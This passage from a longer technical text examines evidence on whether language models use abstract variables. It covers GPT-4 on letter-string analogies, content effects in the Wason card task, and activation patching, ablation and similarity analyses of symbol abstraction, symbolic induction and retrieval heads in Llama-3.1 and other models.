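A program that numbers the letters from zero turns the first line of the problem into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, and the second into 20 21 22 23. Adding one to the last number of the second line gives 20 21 22 24, so the answer is "p d i s". GPT-4 typically wrote such programs without being told to.

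Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the problems. With code, it did about as well as people. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to run code, it solved only 22.5 percent, so the code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped less. The error counts in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) work out to 70 correct answers out of 120 with code, or 58 percent. In that paper, GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems that involved extending a sequence in steps of two, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

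Lewis and Mitchell had already answered the 2024 version. They said that solving the problem requires knowing only which letter follows which, not that "b" is the sixth letter. They had also checked that the models could do this, and GPT-4 was right every time when asked directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet. They argued that turning the puzzle into arithmetic removed what made it a test, since numbers are as familiar to a model as the ordinary alphabet. In the published paper, Webb and colleagues replied to this last point that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did the recasting itself.

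GPT-4 could name the next letter in a list with at most 20 displaced letters, but Webb and colleagues found that it could give the distance between two letters of their fully shuffled alphabet only 10.8 percent of the time. The second task is much harder, so the two sides' results do not necessarily conflict. The counting explanation is therefore convincing for problems with steps of two, but weaker for the simplest problems in the Lewis and Mitchell set, where the step is one and GPT-4 had shown that it could name the next letter.

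GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The problem of interpretation remains, because it would arise even for a model with perfect scores. GPT-4 got more than twice as many answers right with code as without it, though its grasp of the analogy might have been the same in both cases.

### When content changes the answer

Lewis and Mitchell's test assumes that a reasoner who has the abstract rule will apply it equally well to any material, but people don't. The best-known demonstration is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other".

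The answer is D and 7. A D behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D, and many more add the 3 than the 7. In another version, the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same. Psychologists call such differences in performance content effects.

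Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with several models from Google and OpenAI on new versions of three tasks. The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical answer is that seas are smaller than puddles. People and models both did well, and absurd content hardly affected their accuracy.

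People and the models both showed a clear bias when judging syllogisms. One example is the argument that all students read, that some people who read also write essays, and that therefore some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept it, though, because its conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. The models also tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

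On the card puzzle, Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so guessing succeeds one time in six. People did not beat chance overall. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat it on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Most models also did clearly better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, and the large models generally outscored the people.

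People and models made different errors. People tended to pick D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often, and more often picked a number card together with F, the card that makes the "if" part false. People and models had similar accuracy and a similar advantage for familiar content, but their different errors suggest that they were not following the same procedure. The comparison is imperfect because people clicked on cards one by one while a model had to give both in a single answer, and some of the models' errors changed when Lampinen and colleagues scored the answers another way.

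Content effects make it harder to infer from unreliable behaviour that a system lacks symbols. People's answers also vary with content, so if such variation ruled out symbol processing, it would do so in people too, and the symbolic account of the mind would fail for the reasoners it was meant to explain. Defenders of that account therefore have to say that a symbolic process operates alongside other influences on the answer.

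The same could be true of a transformer, in which a head that predicts "A" and another that favours a familiar word can both affect the final logits. The three-stage mechanism can also produce content effects by itself, because similar tokens make the labels less distinct. A model whose answers show a content effect may therefore still have the mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't fully determine those answers.

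### Different procedures, same answers

Random tokens remove most of the content from the ABA puzzle, and Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on rules of this kind. But a model could get a perfect score by more than one procedure. In an ABA prompt, the third item of each example repeats the token four places back, so a model could learn from the examples to copy the token four places before the answer. It would then complete "ks ^ ixe ^" with "ks" without labelling "ks" as an A or looking up what A stands for. The same procedure would work for any tokens.

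This procedure is abstract in the sense that "four back" doesn't depend on the tokens, but it doesn't bind a variable to a value. A behavioural test might expose it, because a model using this procedure will copy the wrong token if an extra separator is added to the last line only. But a model that does use variables might also make mistakes with the odd layout, much as GPT-4 did when the empty cell moved, so failing this test would not identify the procedure either. Models can in fact generalise through different mechanisms, since some networks trained from scratch generalise to new tokens without forming the variable representation that Yang and colleagues describe.

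Much of the evidence that people think in symbols is behavioural: they combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has produced before, and learn from a few examples. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Thomas Griffiths, Webb and three co-authors argue that neural networks now do these things too, by the standards psychologists applied to people, so the behaviour no longer supports the conclusion that either people or networks use symbols. The paper still calls for better tasks, with attention to errors and response times as well as accuracy. It also recommends changing a network's internal representations and observing the effect on its answers, which is not practical with an infant.

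## Causal experiments: swapping and removing the outputs of heads

The usual way to intervene on a language model is activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues used on the stories about drinks. The experimenter stores a component's output, such as that of one attention head at one position, during a run on one prompt, then substitutes it for the same component's output in a run on another. The rest of the second run continues normally, so later layers use the substituted output. If the answer changes, it must depend on something in the component's output.

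Causal mediation analysis uses patching to find the components through which one thing affects another. Changing the rule in a prompt changes the right answer. If that effect passes through a particular head, replacing only that head's output with its output from the changed prompt should move the model part of the way toward the new answer, even though the prompt it is reading still follows the old rule. Yang and colleagues used this method to look for their three kinds of head, then removed heads to see whether the model could do without them.

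### Two pairs of prompts

The choice of prompts determines what patching can detect. If two prompts have the same items but different rules, their answers also differ, so a head whose output differs between them might represent either the rule or the answer. Yang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using two pairs of prompts, a rule pair and a token pair.

```
Rule pair: different rules, same answer
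  ABA   iac ^ ilege ^ iac    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest    ks ^ ixe ^    answer: ks
  ABB   ilege ^ iac ^ iac    yi ^ ptest ^ ptest    ixe ^ ks ^    answer: ks

Token pair: same rule, different answers
  ABA   iac ^ ilege ^ iac    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest    ks ^ ixe ^    answer: ks
  ABA   iac ^ ilege ^ iac    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest    ixe ^ ks ^    answer: ixe
```

In the rule pair, the answer and the third item on each complete line are the same tokens in both prompts. A head that carries only the answer, or only the token at its own position, has the same output in both runs, so swapping that output has no effect. Swapping has an effect only if the head's output depends on the rule.

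If such a head carries the variable, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model treat "ks ^ ixe ^" as the start of an ABB line and answer "ixe". Because "ixe" is not the right answer to either prompt, the patch can't produce it by copying the ABB prompt's answer.

The token pair does the reverse, because only the outputs of heads that carry the answer token should differ between its two prompts. The table shows the three patches, each into the ABA prompt that ends "ks ^ ixe ^".

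| Heads sought | Where the patch goes | Patched from | Answer before | Expected answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | third item of each complete line | ABB prompt of the rule pair | ks | ixe |
| Symbolic induction | final "^" | ABB prompt of the rule pair | ks | ixe |
| Retrieval | final "^" | other prompt of the token pair | ks | ixe |

Yang and colleagues also ran each analysis with the rules exchanged and averaged the results.

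### The causal mediation score

To measure how well a patch works, they took a score from Kevin Wang and colleagues' earlier study of GPT-2 small. It uses the logits of two tokens, the original answer and the answer that the hypothesis predicts after patching:

logit difference = logit of the expected answer − logit of the original answer

*s* = logit difference after patching − logit difference before patching

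Suppose the logits before patching are 12 for "ks" and 8 for "ixe", so the difference is 8 − 12 = −4. Patching changes them to 9 and 11, so the difference becomes 11 − 9 = 2. The score is 2 − (−4) = 6. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "ixe" would rise from about 2 percent to 88 percent.

A patch that raises both logits by the same amount scores zero. A patch that lowers only the logit of "ks", from 12 to 9, scores 3, although the logit of "ixe" is still lower, at 8. A positive score therefore doesn't mean the answer changed. If the starting difference is −4, a head that scores 0.5 lowers the probability of "ks" only from 98 to 97 percent.

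### Where the heads are in Llama-3.1 70B

Llama-3.1 70B got 95 percent of the puzzles right with two examples. Yang and colleagues used 200 prompt pairs to look for each kind of head. According to Wessel, they kept only pairs in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 on both prompts, so the scores describe how the model works when it is confidently right.

They first patched at a coarse level, replacing the combined output of one layer's attention heads and MLP at one position. The rule pair produced an effect in the early layers, mostly at the third items of the complete lines, and another in the middle layers at the final "^". The token pair produced an effect in the late layers, also at the final "^". The hypothesis predicts these locations and this order.

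They then patched the 5,120 heads one at a time. With so many heads, some will score above zero by chance, and a test that wrongly accepts 5 percent of useless heads would accept about 256 of them here. Yang and colleagues avoided this with a permutation test, which estimates how high the scores can go by chance. Each prompt pair gives a logit difference before patching and one after. If patching a head has no effect, the two are interchangeable, so the test swaps them at random, with a probability of one half for each pair, and recomputes every head's average score. After 5,000 such shuffles, it sets a threshold that the highest score among all the heads exceeds in less than 5 percent of shuffles. Only heads whose scores before shuffling exceed this threshold count as significant.

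Fairly few heads passed, and they followed the same three-stage pattern. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored about 0.5, the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1 and the strongest retrieval heads about 1.2. Heads that scored high for one kind tended to score near zero for the other two.

Almost any method of solving the puzzle would produce part of this pattern. Information about the rule has to travel from the complete lines to the final "^", so patching the third items can affect the output only before that information has moved, and patching the final position can affect it only afterwards. The model also can't determine the right token before it has the rule.

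The more informative finding is that, in the middle layers, the final "^" carries the rule but not yet the answer. A model could work without this stage by applying the rule at the two items on the last line and marking one as the answer, so that the final position only had to copy it. The middle-layer effect for the rule pair would then have appeared at those two items instead.

### What contrasting prompts leave out

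Patching between two prompts can only find parts of the model that behave differently on them. Wessel points out that it may miss early heads that support both rules. These could include much of what the hypothesis needs. The heads that detect that an item comes third on its line, and any heads that mark which line is unfinished, do the same thing for ABA and ABB. Swapping their outputs between the prompts of a rule pair would change little, so they would score about zero however important they were. The analysis therefore can't show what marks the current line for the retrieval heads.

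Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that matter only in combination. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a small circuit that needs both of the words "Nobel" and "Peace". One head passes on "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring only one of these inputs in a run on a corrupted prompt does not bring back the answer, so the test finds the neuron but neither input. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) describe the heads that causal mediation analysis finds as reliably relevant, but say it may overlook many others.

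A harder problem is telling what the heads it does find represent. The rule pair singles out heads whose outputs depend on the rule, but those outputs need not represent variables. A model that copied by distance would also have such a head at the final "^", with an output that represented "four back" under ABA and "two back" under ABB. Patching "two back" into the ABA prompt would make the model answer "ixe", as the hypothesis predicts for a patched B. The same would be true of a head whose output represented "first item" or "second item".

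Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that an experimenter's interactions with a model can't tell apart. An experiment supports the class without showing which hypothesis in it is correct. Here the class contains a hypothesis for every token-independent signal that differs between ABA and ABB and can guide the choice on the last line. The patching results are good evidence that the model uses such a signal, which rules out a model that knows only which particular tokens go together. They don't show that the signal stands for A and B.

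The final position has a further complication because the two prompts in a rule pair end with the same "^", but the item before it is "ixe" in one and "ks" in the other. Li and Webb faced this problem more directly when they ran the patching test on their small networks. Their prompts ended with the last item itself, so the final input token differed between the two prompts. They noted that the effect there did not clearly reflect the rule, and relied on the effect at the third item, where the tokens matched.

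In the Llama experiment, a head that copies the last item to the final "^" could interfere in the same way. When the patch goes from ABB into ABA, this head brings in "ks", the original answer, and gets a negative score. When the patch goes the other way, it brings in "ixe", the expected answer, and gets a positive score. Averaging the two directions should roughly cancel these scores out, but analyses that keep the directions separate don't have this safeguard.

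### Removing heads

Patching measures whether a head can influence the answer. To test whether the model needs the heads, Yang and colleagues ablated them, which means removing their outputs. For each kind of head, they ranked all the heads in the model by their score for that kind, then removed the top head, the top two, and so on until they had removed every head. At each step, they measured the probability of the right answer on 40 prompts not used in the mediation analysis.

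Removing enough heads will break any model, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they took each head they had removed and instead removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. In the other, they removed the same number of heads at random, and repeated this ten times. When they removed heads in order of score, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the controls, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all the heads.

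The controls show that the number of heads removed, or the layers they came from, is not enough to explain the collapse. One weakness of the controls is that they are an easy comparison. Wessel found that in smaller models about 90 percent of heads have scores near zero on this task, so a random selection consists mostly of heads that do little for it. The control that removes the lowest-scoring heads may be easier still. Some heads have negative scores, meaning that patching them moves the answer away from the expected one. Depending on what those heads normally do, the model might lose little without them, or even improve.

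The effect of ablation also depends on how a head's output is removed. Ablation often means setting the output to zero, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that this by construction puts a model outside its normal range of activations. Later layers then receive combinations of activations that did not occur in training, which may worsen the answer in addition to the effect of the missing information. Ablating low-scoring heads as a control accounts for this only if their outputs are normally about as large as those of the high-scoring heads. If the high-scoring heads usually write larger vectors, removing them disrupts the model more, whatever information the vectors carry.

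The main weakness of the ablations is that they don't show whether the removed heads matter only for abstract rules. Yang and colleagues report results for ABA and ABB puzzles, but a model without its top symbolic induction heads might also fail to translate a word from a few examples, or to continue any list at all. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares heads in 12 language models and concludes that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a head's symbolic induction score and its function vector score, and consider the two essentially the same set of heads. Removing them should therefore hurt few-shot learning even on tasks that don't involve abstract variables.

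Other kinds of heads also matter for abstract patterns. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing even a few standard induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern recognition tasks by up to about 32 percent. Standard and symbolic induction heads are largely different heads in Llama-3.1 70B, where the correlation between heads' scores for the two kinds is only 0.11. The tasks and models differ from those in the Yang experiments, but the result suggests that the three kinds of head identified there may not be the only ones involved.

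### "Sufficient and necessary"

Yang and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that all three kinds of head are sufficient and necessary for the task, though both terms need a narrow reading.

"Sufficient" here means that changing the heads' outputs changes the model's answers in the predicted way. The scores support this modest claim, but a single head usually has only a small effect. If the model gives "ks" a probability of at least 0.9, the logit for "ks" is at least 2.2 above the logit for "ixe", so a symbol abstraction head with a score of 0.5 can't reverse the answer unless several heads act together.

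Most readers would take "sufficient" to mean that these heads could do the job without the others. The Yang experiments don't test this, because they leave every other head and every MLP in place while patching. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) ran such a test on a model of proteins, setting everything outside the proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the circuit still produced the behaviour.

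A head's ability to change the answer is weak evidence that the model needs it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that the two properties depend on generally unrelated quantities. Redundancy is the clearest case. If five heads each carry enough information about the rule to determine the answer, patching any one of them reverses the answer, but removing one has no effect because four remain. Yang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, which deals with much of this problem because the spare heads are also removed once the ranking reaches them. Their result therefore applies to groups of heads, and no individual head has to be necessary.

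Nam and colleagues provide the closest check on the claim, though it isn't fully independent because two of them, Yukang Yang and Jonathan Cohen, also worked on the original paper. Their method, causal head gating, multiplies the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the right continuation as well as possible. The method doesn't start from a hypothesis about what any head does.

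A gate may end up at 1 because the head is useful or because the head makes no difference. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays near 1 despite the pressure towards 0 helps with the task, and they call it facilitating. A head whose gate stays near 0 despite the pressure towards 1 interferes with the task. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

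They applied this to ABA and ABB puzzles in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and repeated the causal mediation analysis there. The heads that passed the permutation test had much higher facilitation scores than the rest (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵). There is therefore evidence from two quite different methods that these heads help.

To compute those scores, however, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 20 times and gave each head its highest score from any run, because different runs can settle on different sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task. On a set of syntax problems, 72.8 percent of the heads in this model were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 0.7 percent were in all ten. The comparison shows that the mediating heads belong to some set of heads that can solve the puzzle. If the puzzle resembles the syntax problems in this respect, the model has several ways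 to solve it, and few of the heads would be strictly necessary.

The experiments support the claims that the identified heads carry information about the rule or the answer, and that the model relies heavily on the highest-scoring ones to solve the puzzle. Establishing that these heads and no others make up the mechanism would require showing that the ablated model still does other tasks well and that the identified heads still work when the others are removed.

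### Thirteen models

Yang and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis on 12 other open models, this time with ten examples in each prompt. Including Llama-3.1 70B, the 13 models are four sizes of GPT-2 (from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), three of Gemma-2, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama-3.1. The nine models outside the GPT-2 family solved the puzzle almost perfectly, and all nine had significant heads of all three kinds, in the predicted order.

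The GPT-2 models did poorly on the puzzle and had almost no symbol abstraction heads. The smallest and largest models had none that reached significance, and the two in between had a few with very low scores. Looking at the two rules separately, Yang and colleagues found only a handful of these heads for ABA and none for ABB. They take this as further support for the link between the mechanism and the ability, and suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data.

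Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the smallest Gemma-2 has the mechanism and is only a little bigger than the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The amount or kind of training data is a better candidate. But all four failures come from one old model family, so the survey can't separate these explanations or show that GPT-2 fails because it lacks these heads.

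All four GPT-2 models had significant symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, but almost no symbol abstraction heads. The strongest symbolic induction heads had scores between roughly 2 and 5. This is also puzzling if symbolic induction heads work on variables that symbol abstraction heads produce. The rule may reach the final position through many heads that are each too weak to detect, or by a route that involves no variables. In either case, a high score at the final "^" is not enough to show that the first stage of the mechanism is in place.

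Wessel has since reproduced the three stages in two of the smaller models, Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1-8B, and found them in a newer model, Qwen 3-4B. The table lists the strongest head of each kind when the prompt has ten examples, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | layer 6, score 2.07 | layer 14, score 9.02 | layer 18, score 6.73 |
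| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | layer 14, score 1.30 | layer 13, score 6.39 | layer 16, score 7.47 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | layer 19, score 1.12 | layer 20, score 1.67 | layer 24, score 3.69 |

Gemma shows the three stages most clearly. In Llama, the strongest symbol abstraction head is one layer above the strongest symbolic induction head, so it can't supply that head's input, though the second strongest abstraction head, in layer 9, could. In Qwen, the strongest retrieval head, head 31 of layer 24, is also among the top five symbolic induction heads. Layer 19 of 36 is late for a stage described as "early". The stages seem to be a real tendency, but they overlap in some models.

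Single heads tend to score lower in larger models, at least in two of the families. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, the strongest symbolic induction head scored around 7 in Llama-3.1 8B and a little over 1 in the 70B model. In Qwen2.5, the top score fell from about 3 in the 7B model to under 1 in the 72B model. This would be expected if larger models spread the computation over more heads, but Gemma-2 doesn't follow the trend, and logits aren't strictly comparable between models.

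### Letter strings and word pairs

The ABA and ABB rules require only judging whether two items are the same. Yang and colleagues also ran the mediation analysis in Llama-3.1 70B on two tasks that involve other relations. The first was the letter-string analogy. Under the successor rule, the last of three letters moves one step forward in the alphabet, so "i j k" becomes "i j l". Under the predecessor rule, the first letter moves one step back, so "j k l" becomes "i k l". Because both results begin with "i" and end with "l", the experimenters could build pairs of problems whose answers share first and last letters but follow different rules. With two examples, the model got all three letters right on 99.2 percent of successor problems and 82.0 percent of predecessor problems.

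The other task used pairs of words that are either synonyms or antonyms. A prompt might contain "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave", followed by "lazy :", and "idle" is a correct answer. Its partner contains "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", followed by "energetic :", and has the same answer. The experimenters generated the words with GPT-4 and checked them by hand, which left 46 sets of four. They counted the model as right if it preferred the correct answer to the one the other relation would give, so guessing would score 50 percent. The model got 77.0 percent on synonyms and 88.4 percent on antonyms.

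Both tasks again produced three groups of significant heads, in the early, middle and late layers. To see whether the same heads were significant in each case, Yang and colleagues correlated the scores of all the heads between the two rules of each task and between tasks. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
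|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB task and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB task and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The correlations between the ABA/ABB task and letter strings are moderate for symbolic induction and retrieval heads and low for symbol abstraction heads. Similarly, Wessel found that in Gemma 2-2B the same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head ranked first on both tasks, but the top-ranked symbol abstraction heads differed. That would make sense if the later stages can work with whatever rule the early ones extract, while detecting a repeated token and detecting a step in the alphabet take different heads.

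Letter strings also need an operation beyond the three stages, because the missing letter may not be in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that, in this task, the MLPs had most of their effect in layers after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the model first retrieves the corresponding letter from the unfinished example, and that the MLPs then turn it into its successor or predecessor.

The word pairs fit the hypothesis less well. Their retrieval scores are unrelated to those on the other tasks, and their symbol abstraction scores are nearly unrelated. The symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms have a correlation of −0.63, so heads with high scores for one relation tend to have low or negative scores for the other. Yang and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, with the model following the same strategy in all three tasks but using partly different heads.

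The design of the word pairs suggests another explanation. For both prompts to have the answer "idle", they must end with different words, "lazy" in the synonym prompt and "energetic" in the antonym prompt. A head could bring the meaning of this last word to the final position without carrying any information about the relation. Patching such a head from the synonym prompt into the antonym prompt replaces "energetic" with "lazy", which favours the original answer, "idle", and gives the head a negative score. Patching in the other direction replaces "lazy" with "energetic", which favours a word such as "active". The hypothesis predicts this answer, so the head gets a positive score.

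Heads of this sort would make the correlation negative even if no head specialised in a relation. The same problem could arise in the ABA/ABB task, but averaging the two directions should remove most of it. Yang and colleagues reported the directions separately for the word-pair task because the scores disagreed so much, so some of the heads they label symbolic induction heads there may only carry the meaning of a word.

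The label "retrieval" also means something different here. The word "idle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so no head can retrieve it by following a pointer to an earlier position. The late heads may retrieve "lazy", with later layers finding a synonym, much as the MLPs seem to do for letter strings. But the token version of this test compares two prompts with the same relation and entirely different words, so any head at the final position that carries information about either the question word or the answer would score highly.

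## What the heads attend to and represent

Patching can show that a head's output affects the answer, but it reveals little about what the output contains. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded the same heads in Llama-3.1 70B without interfering with the model. They looked at where the heads attend, compared the heads' output vectors across prompts, and trained a decoder to read the variable from those vectors. These analyses don't show cause and effect by themselves, but they can compare prompts with no tokens in common. The hypothesis requires the A on an "iac" line to resemble the A on a "ptest" line, and patching between two prompts built from the same tokens can't test this.

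### Where the heads attend

For each head, they averaged the attention weights over 1,378 ABA prompts and 1,378 ABB prompts that the model had answered correctly. For each kind of head, they then averaged the significant heads, giving more weight to those with higher causal mediation scores.

The results largely matched the predictions. At the third item of a complete line, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. From the final "^", symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the complete lines, while retrieval heads attended to the first item of the last line under ABA and to the second under ABB. Li and Webb later found the same pattern at the third item in a small transformer they trained from scratch.

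The attention is not very concentrated, though. The plotted weights reach about 0.2 for the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads and about 0.3 for the retrieval heads, whereas the toy head in the worked example put 0.98 on the matching item. The plots leave out the special token that marks the beginning of the text, where induction heads attend when they have nothing to copy, and some of the missing weight may fall there. Attention to that token would do little harm, because nothing precedes it and its value vector is therefore the same in every prompt. Weight on it weakens a label without mixing up A and B.

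The patterns for the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were also clearer on the second example than on the first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. The toy head would not show this difference, because it only compares items within one line. A real model may need the first line to identify where one example ends and the next begins.

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is. The patching results partly show what it is for the symbol abstraction heads. A head that retrieved only the matched token would have scored zero, because that token is the same in both prompts of a rule pair. The significant heads must therefore retrieve something else about the matched item, most likely its position in the line.

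The retrieval heads attended to the last line, even though the complete lines also contain items labelled A and B. Something must therefore distinguish the last line from the others, but the weights don't show what it is.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests a hypothesis about what vectors represent. The experimenter runs many prompts, records one vector for each, and computes how similar every pair of vectors is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The hypothesis predicts which pairs should be similar, and the correlation between predicted and measured similarities across all pairs shows how well it describes the vectors.

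Yang and colleagues needed prompts that separate the variable from the token, so they built four from each set of tokens.

```

variable  answer
1  ABA   iac ^ ilege ^ iac   ptest ^ yi ^ ptest   ks ^ ixe ^    A     ks
2  ABA   iac ^ ilege ^ iac   ptest ^ yi ^ ptest   ixe ^ ks ^    A     ixe
3  ABB   ilege ^ iac ^ iac   yi ^ ptest ^ ptest   ixe ^ ks ^    B     ks
4  ABB   ilege ^ iac ^ iac   yi ^ ptest ^ ptest   ks ^ ixe ^    B     ixe
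```

If the vector at the final "^" represents the variable, prompt 1 should resemble prompt 2 and every ABA prompt made from other tokens. If the vector represents the answer token, prompt 1 should resemble only prompt 3, and prompt 2 only prompt 4. Forty sets of tokens give 160 prompts and 12,720 pairs of prompts.

They ran this analysis on the heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, each at the position where the hypothesis makes a prediction. The table gives the correlations.

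| Head type | Vector | Measured at | Variable pattern | Token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | query | third items of the complete lines | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Symbol abstraction | key | first two items of the complete lines | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Symbol abstraction | value | first two items of the complete lines | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction | output | third items of the complete lines | 0.56 | 0.24 |
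| Symbolic induction | value | third items of the complete lines | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | output | final "^" | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | query | final "^" | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval | key | first two items of the last line | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval | value | first two items of the last line | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | output | final "^" | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The main test is of the heads' outputs, and the results match the predictions. Symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produce similar vectors for prompts that share a variable, and retrieval heads produce similar vectors for prompts that share an answer. Within a single retrieval head, the queries depend on the variable and the values depend on the token, which is the predicted change from variable to token.

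Yang and colleagues chose the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads with a patching test that a head passes only if its output differs between ABA and ABB prompts, so that difference was guaranteed. The new finding is that ABA prompts made from entirely different tokens yield similar outputs, which would not happen if a head encoded the rule differently for each set of tokens.

Like patching, though, the analysis can't show that the signal is a variable, because a head whose output meant "copy from four back" or "copy the first item" would fit the variable pattern just as well.

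### Reading the correlations

The two columns of correlations are not on the same scale. Among the 12,720 pairs of outputs at the final "^", about half share a variable but only 80 share an answer. When a predicted pattern is yes for some pairs and no for the rest, its correlation with the measured similarities is

correlation = *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*d* is how much more similar the matching pairs are than the others, in standard deviations, and *p* is the share of pairs that match. The square root is 0.50 for the variable pattern and 0.08 for the token pattern, so the same *d* gives a correlation about one-sixth as large for tokens.

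The retrieval heads' 0.35 corresponds to a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations between prompts with the same answer and other prompts, so these heads look better than 0.35 suggests. For the symbolic induction outputs, the token's 0.03 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the variable, so the token's share is small but larger than 0.03 suggests.

Yang and colleagues also compared prompts that the model got right with prompts it got wrong. For symbol abstraction heads, the average correlation with the variable pattern was 0.52 on correct trials and 0.47 on errors. For symbolic induction heads, it was 0.63 on correct trials and 0.49 on errors. Both differences were significant. The drop is larger in the second stage, so the model seems to lose more of the rule when it combines the examples than when it labels them. Much of the pattern remains even on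 errors, so some mistakes may arise later, for instance when the model looks up the token.

These figures are averages of the correlations for individual heads, whereas the table shows similarities pooled over heads. The two are close on correct trials, which suggests that the variable pattern is present in typical heads and isn't a product of pooling.

### Keys that hold more than tokens

The keys of symbol abstraction heads fit the variable pattern much better than the token pattern (0.62 versus 0.22). This is unexpected under the hypothesis that these heads compare tokens, because their keys should then hold tokens.

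Part of the explanation is that the test can't distinguish variables from positions where it measures the keys, because the first item on a line is always A and the second always B. The 0.62 shows that keys at first items are similar whatever the tokens are, but position alone could produce that similarity. The same ambiguity affects the values, at 0.67, but it isn't a problem there because the hypothesis is that the values hold positions.

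Keys can hold both a position and a token, in different directions of the vector. Few pairs share a token, so the keys could carry plenty of token information despite a correlation of 0.22. The position part affects attention only if the query responds to it. Suppose the toy head gives every first item an extra score of 1, on top of the 4 for a matching token. The weight on the first item under ABA then rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and the weight on the second item under ABB falls from 0.98 to 0.95. A mild preference for the first position therefore leaves the labels unchanged, but a strong one would make the head label ABB lines as ABA.

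As predicted, the queries follow the token more than the variable, but their correlation with the variable pattern is still 0.30. Before any symbol abstraction head has acted, nothing should mark the third item as an A or a B, so a query that already reflects the variable probably belongs to a head in a higher layer, which reads a label that a lower head wrote. Such a head could find the first item by matching "first" with "first" instead of comparing tokens, and its attention pattern would look the same.

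If this happens, some of the heads that Yang and colleagues call symbol abstraction heads only pass on or strengthen an existing label, rather than abstracting anything. The spread of these heads over layers makes this plausible. In Gemma 2-2B, the five strongest that Wessel found with ten examples are in layers 6, 8, 10 and 12. Analysing the queries layer by layer would show whether the lower heads compare tokens and the higher ones compare labels, but the published correlations pool all the significant heads.

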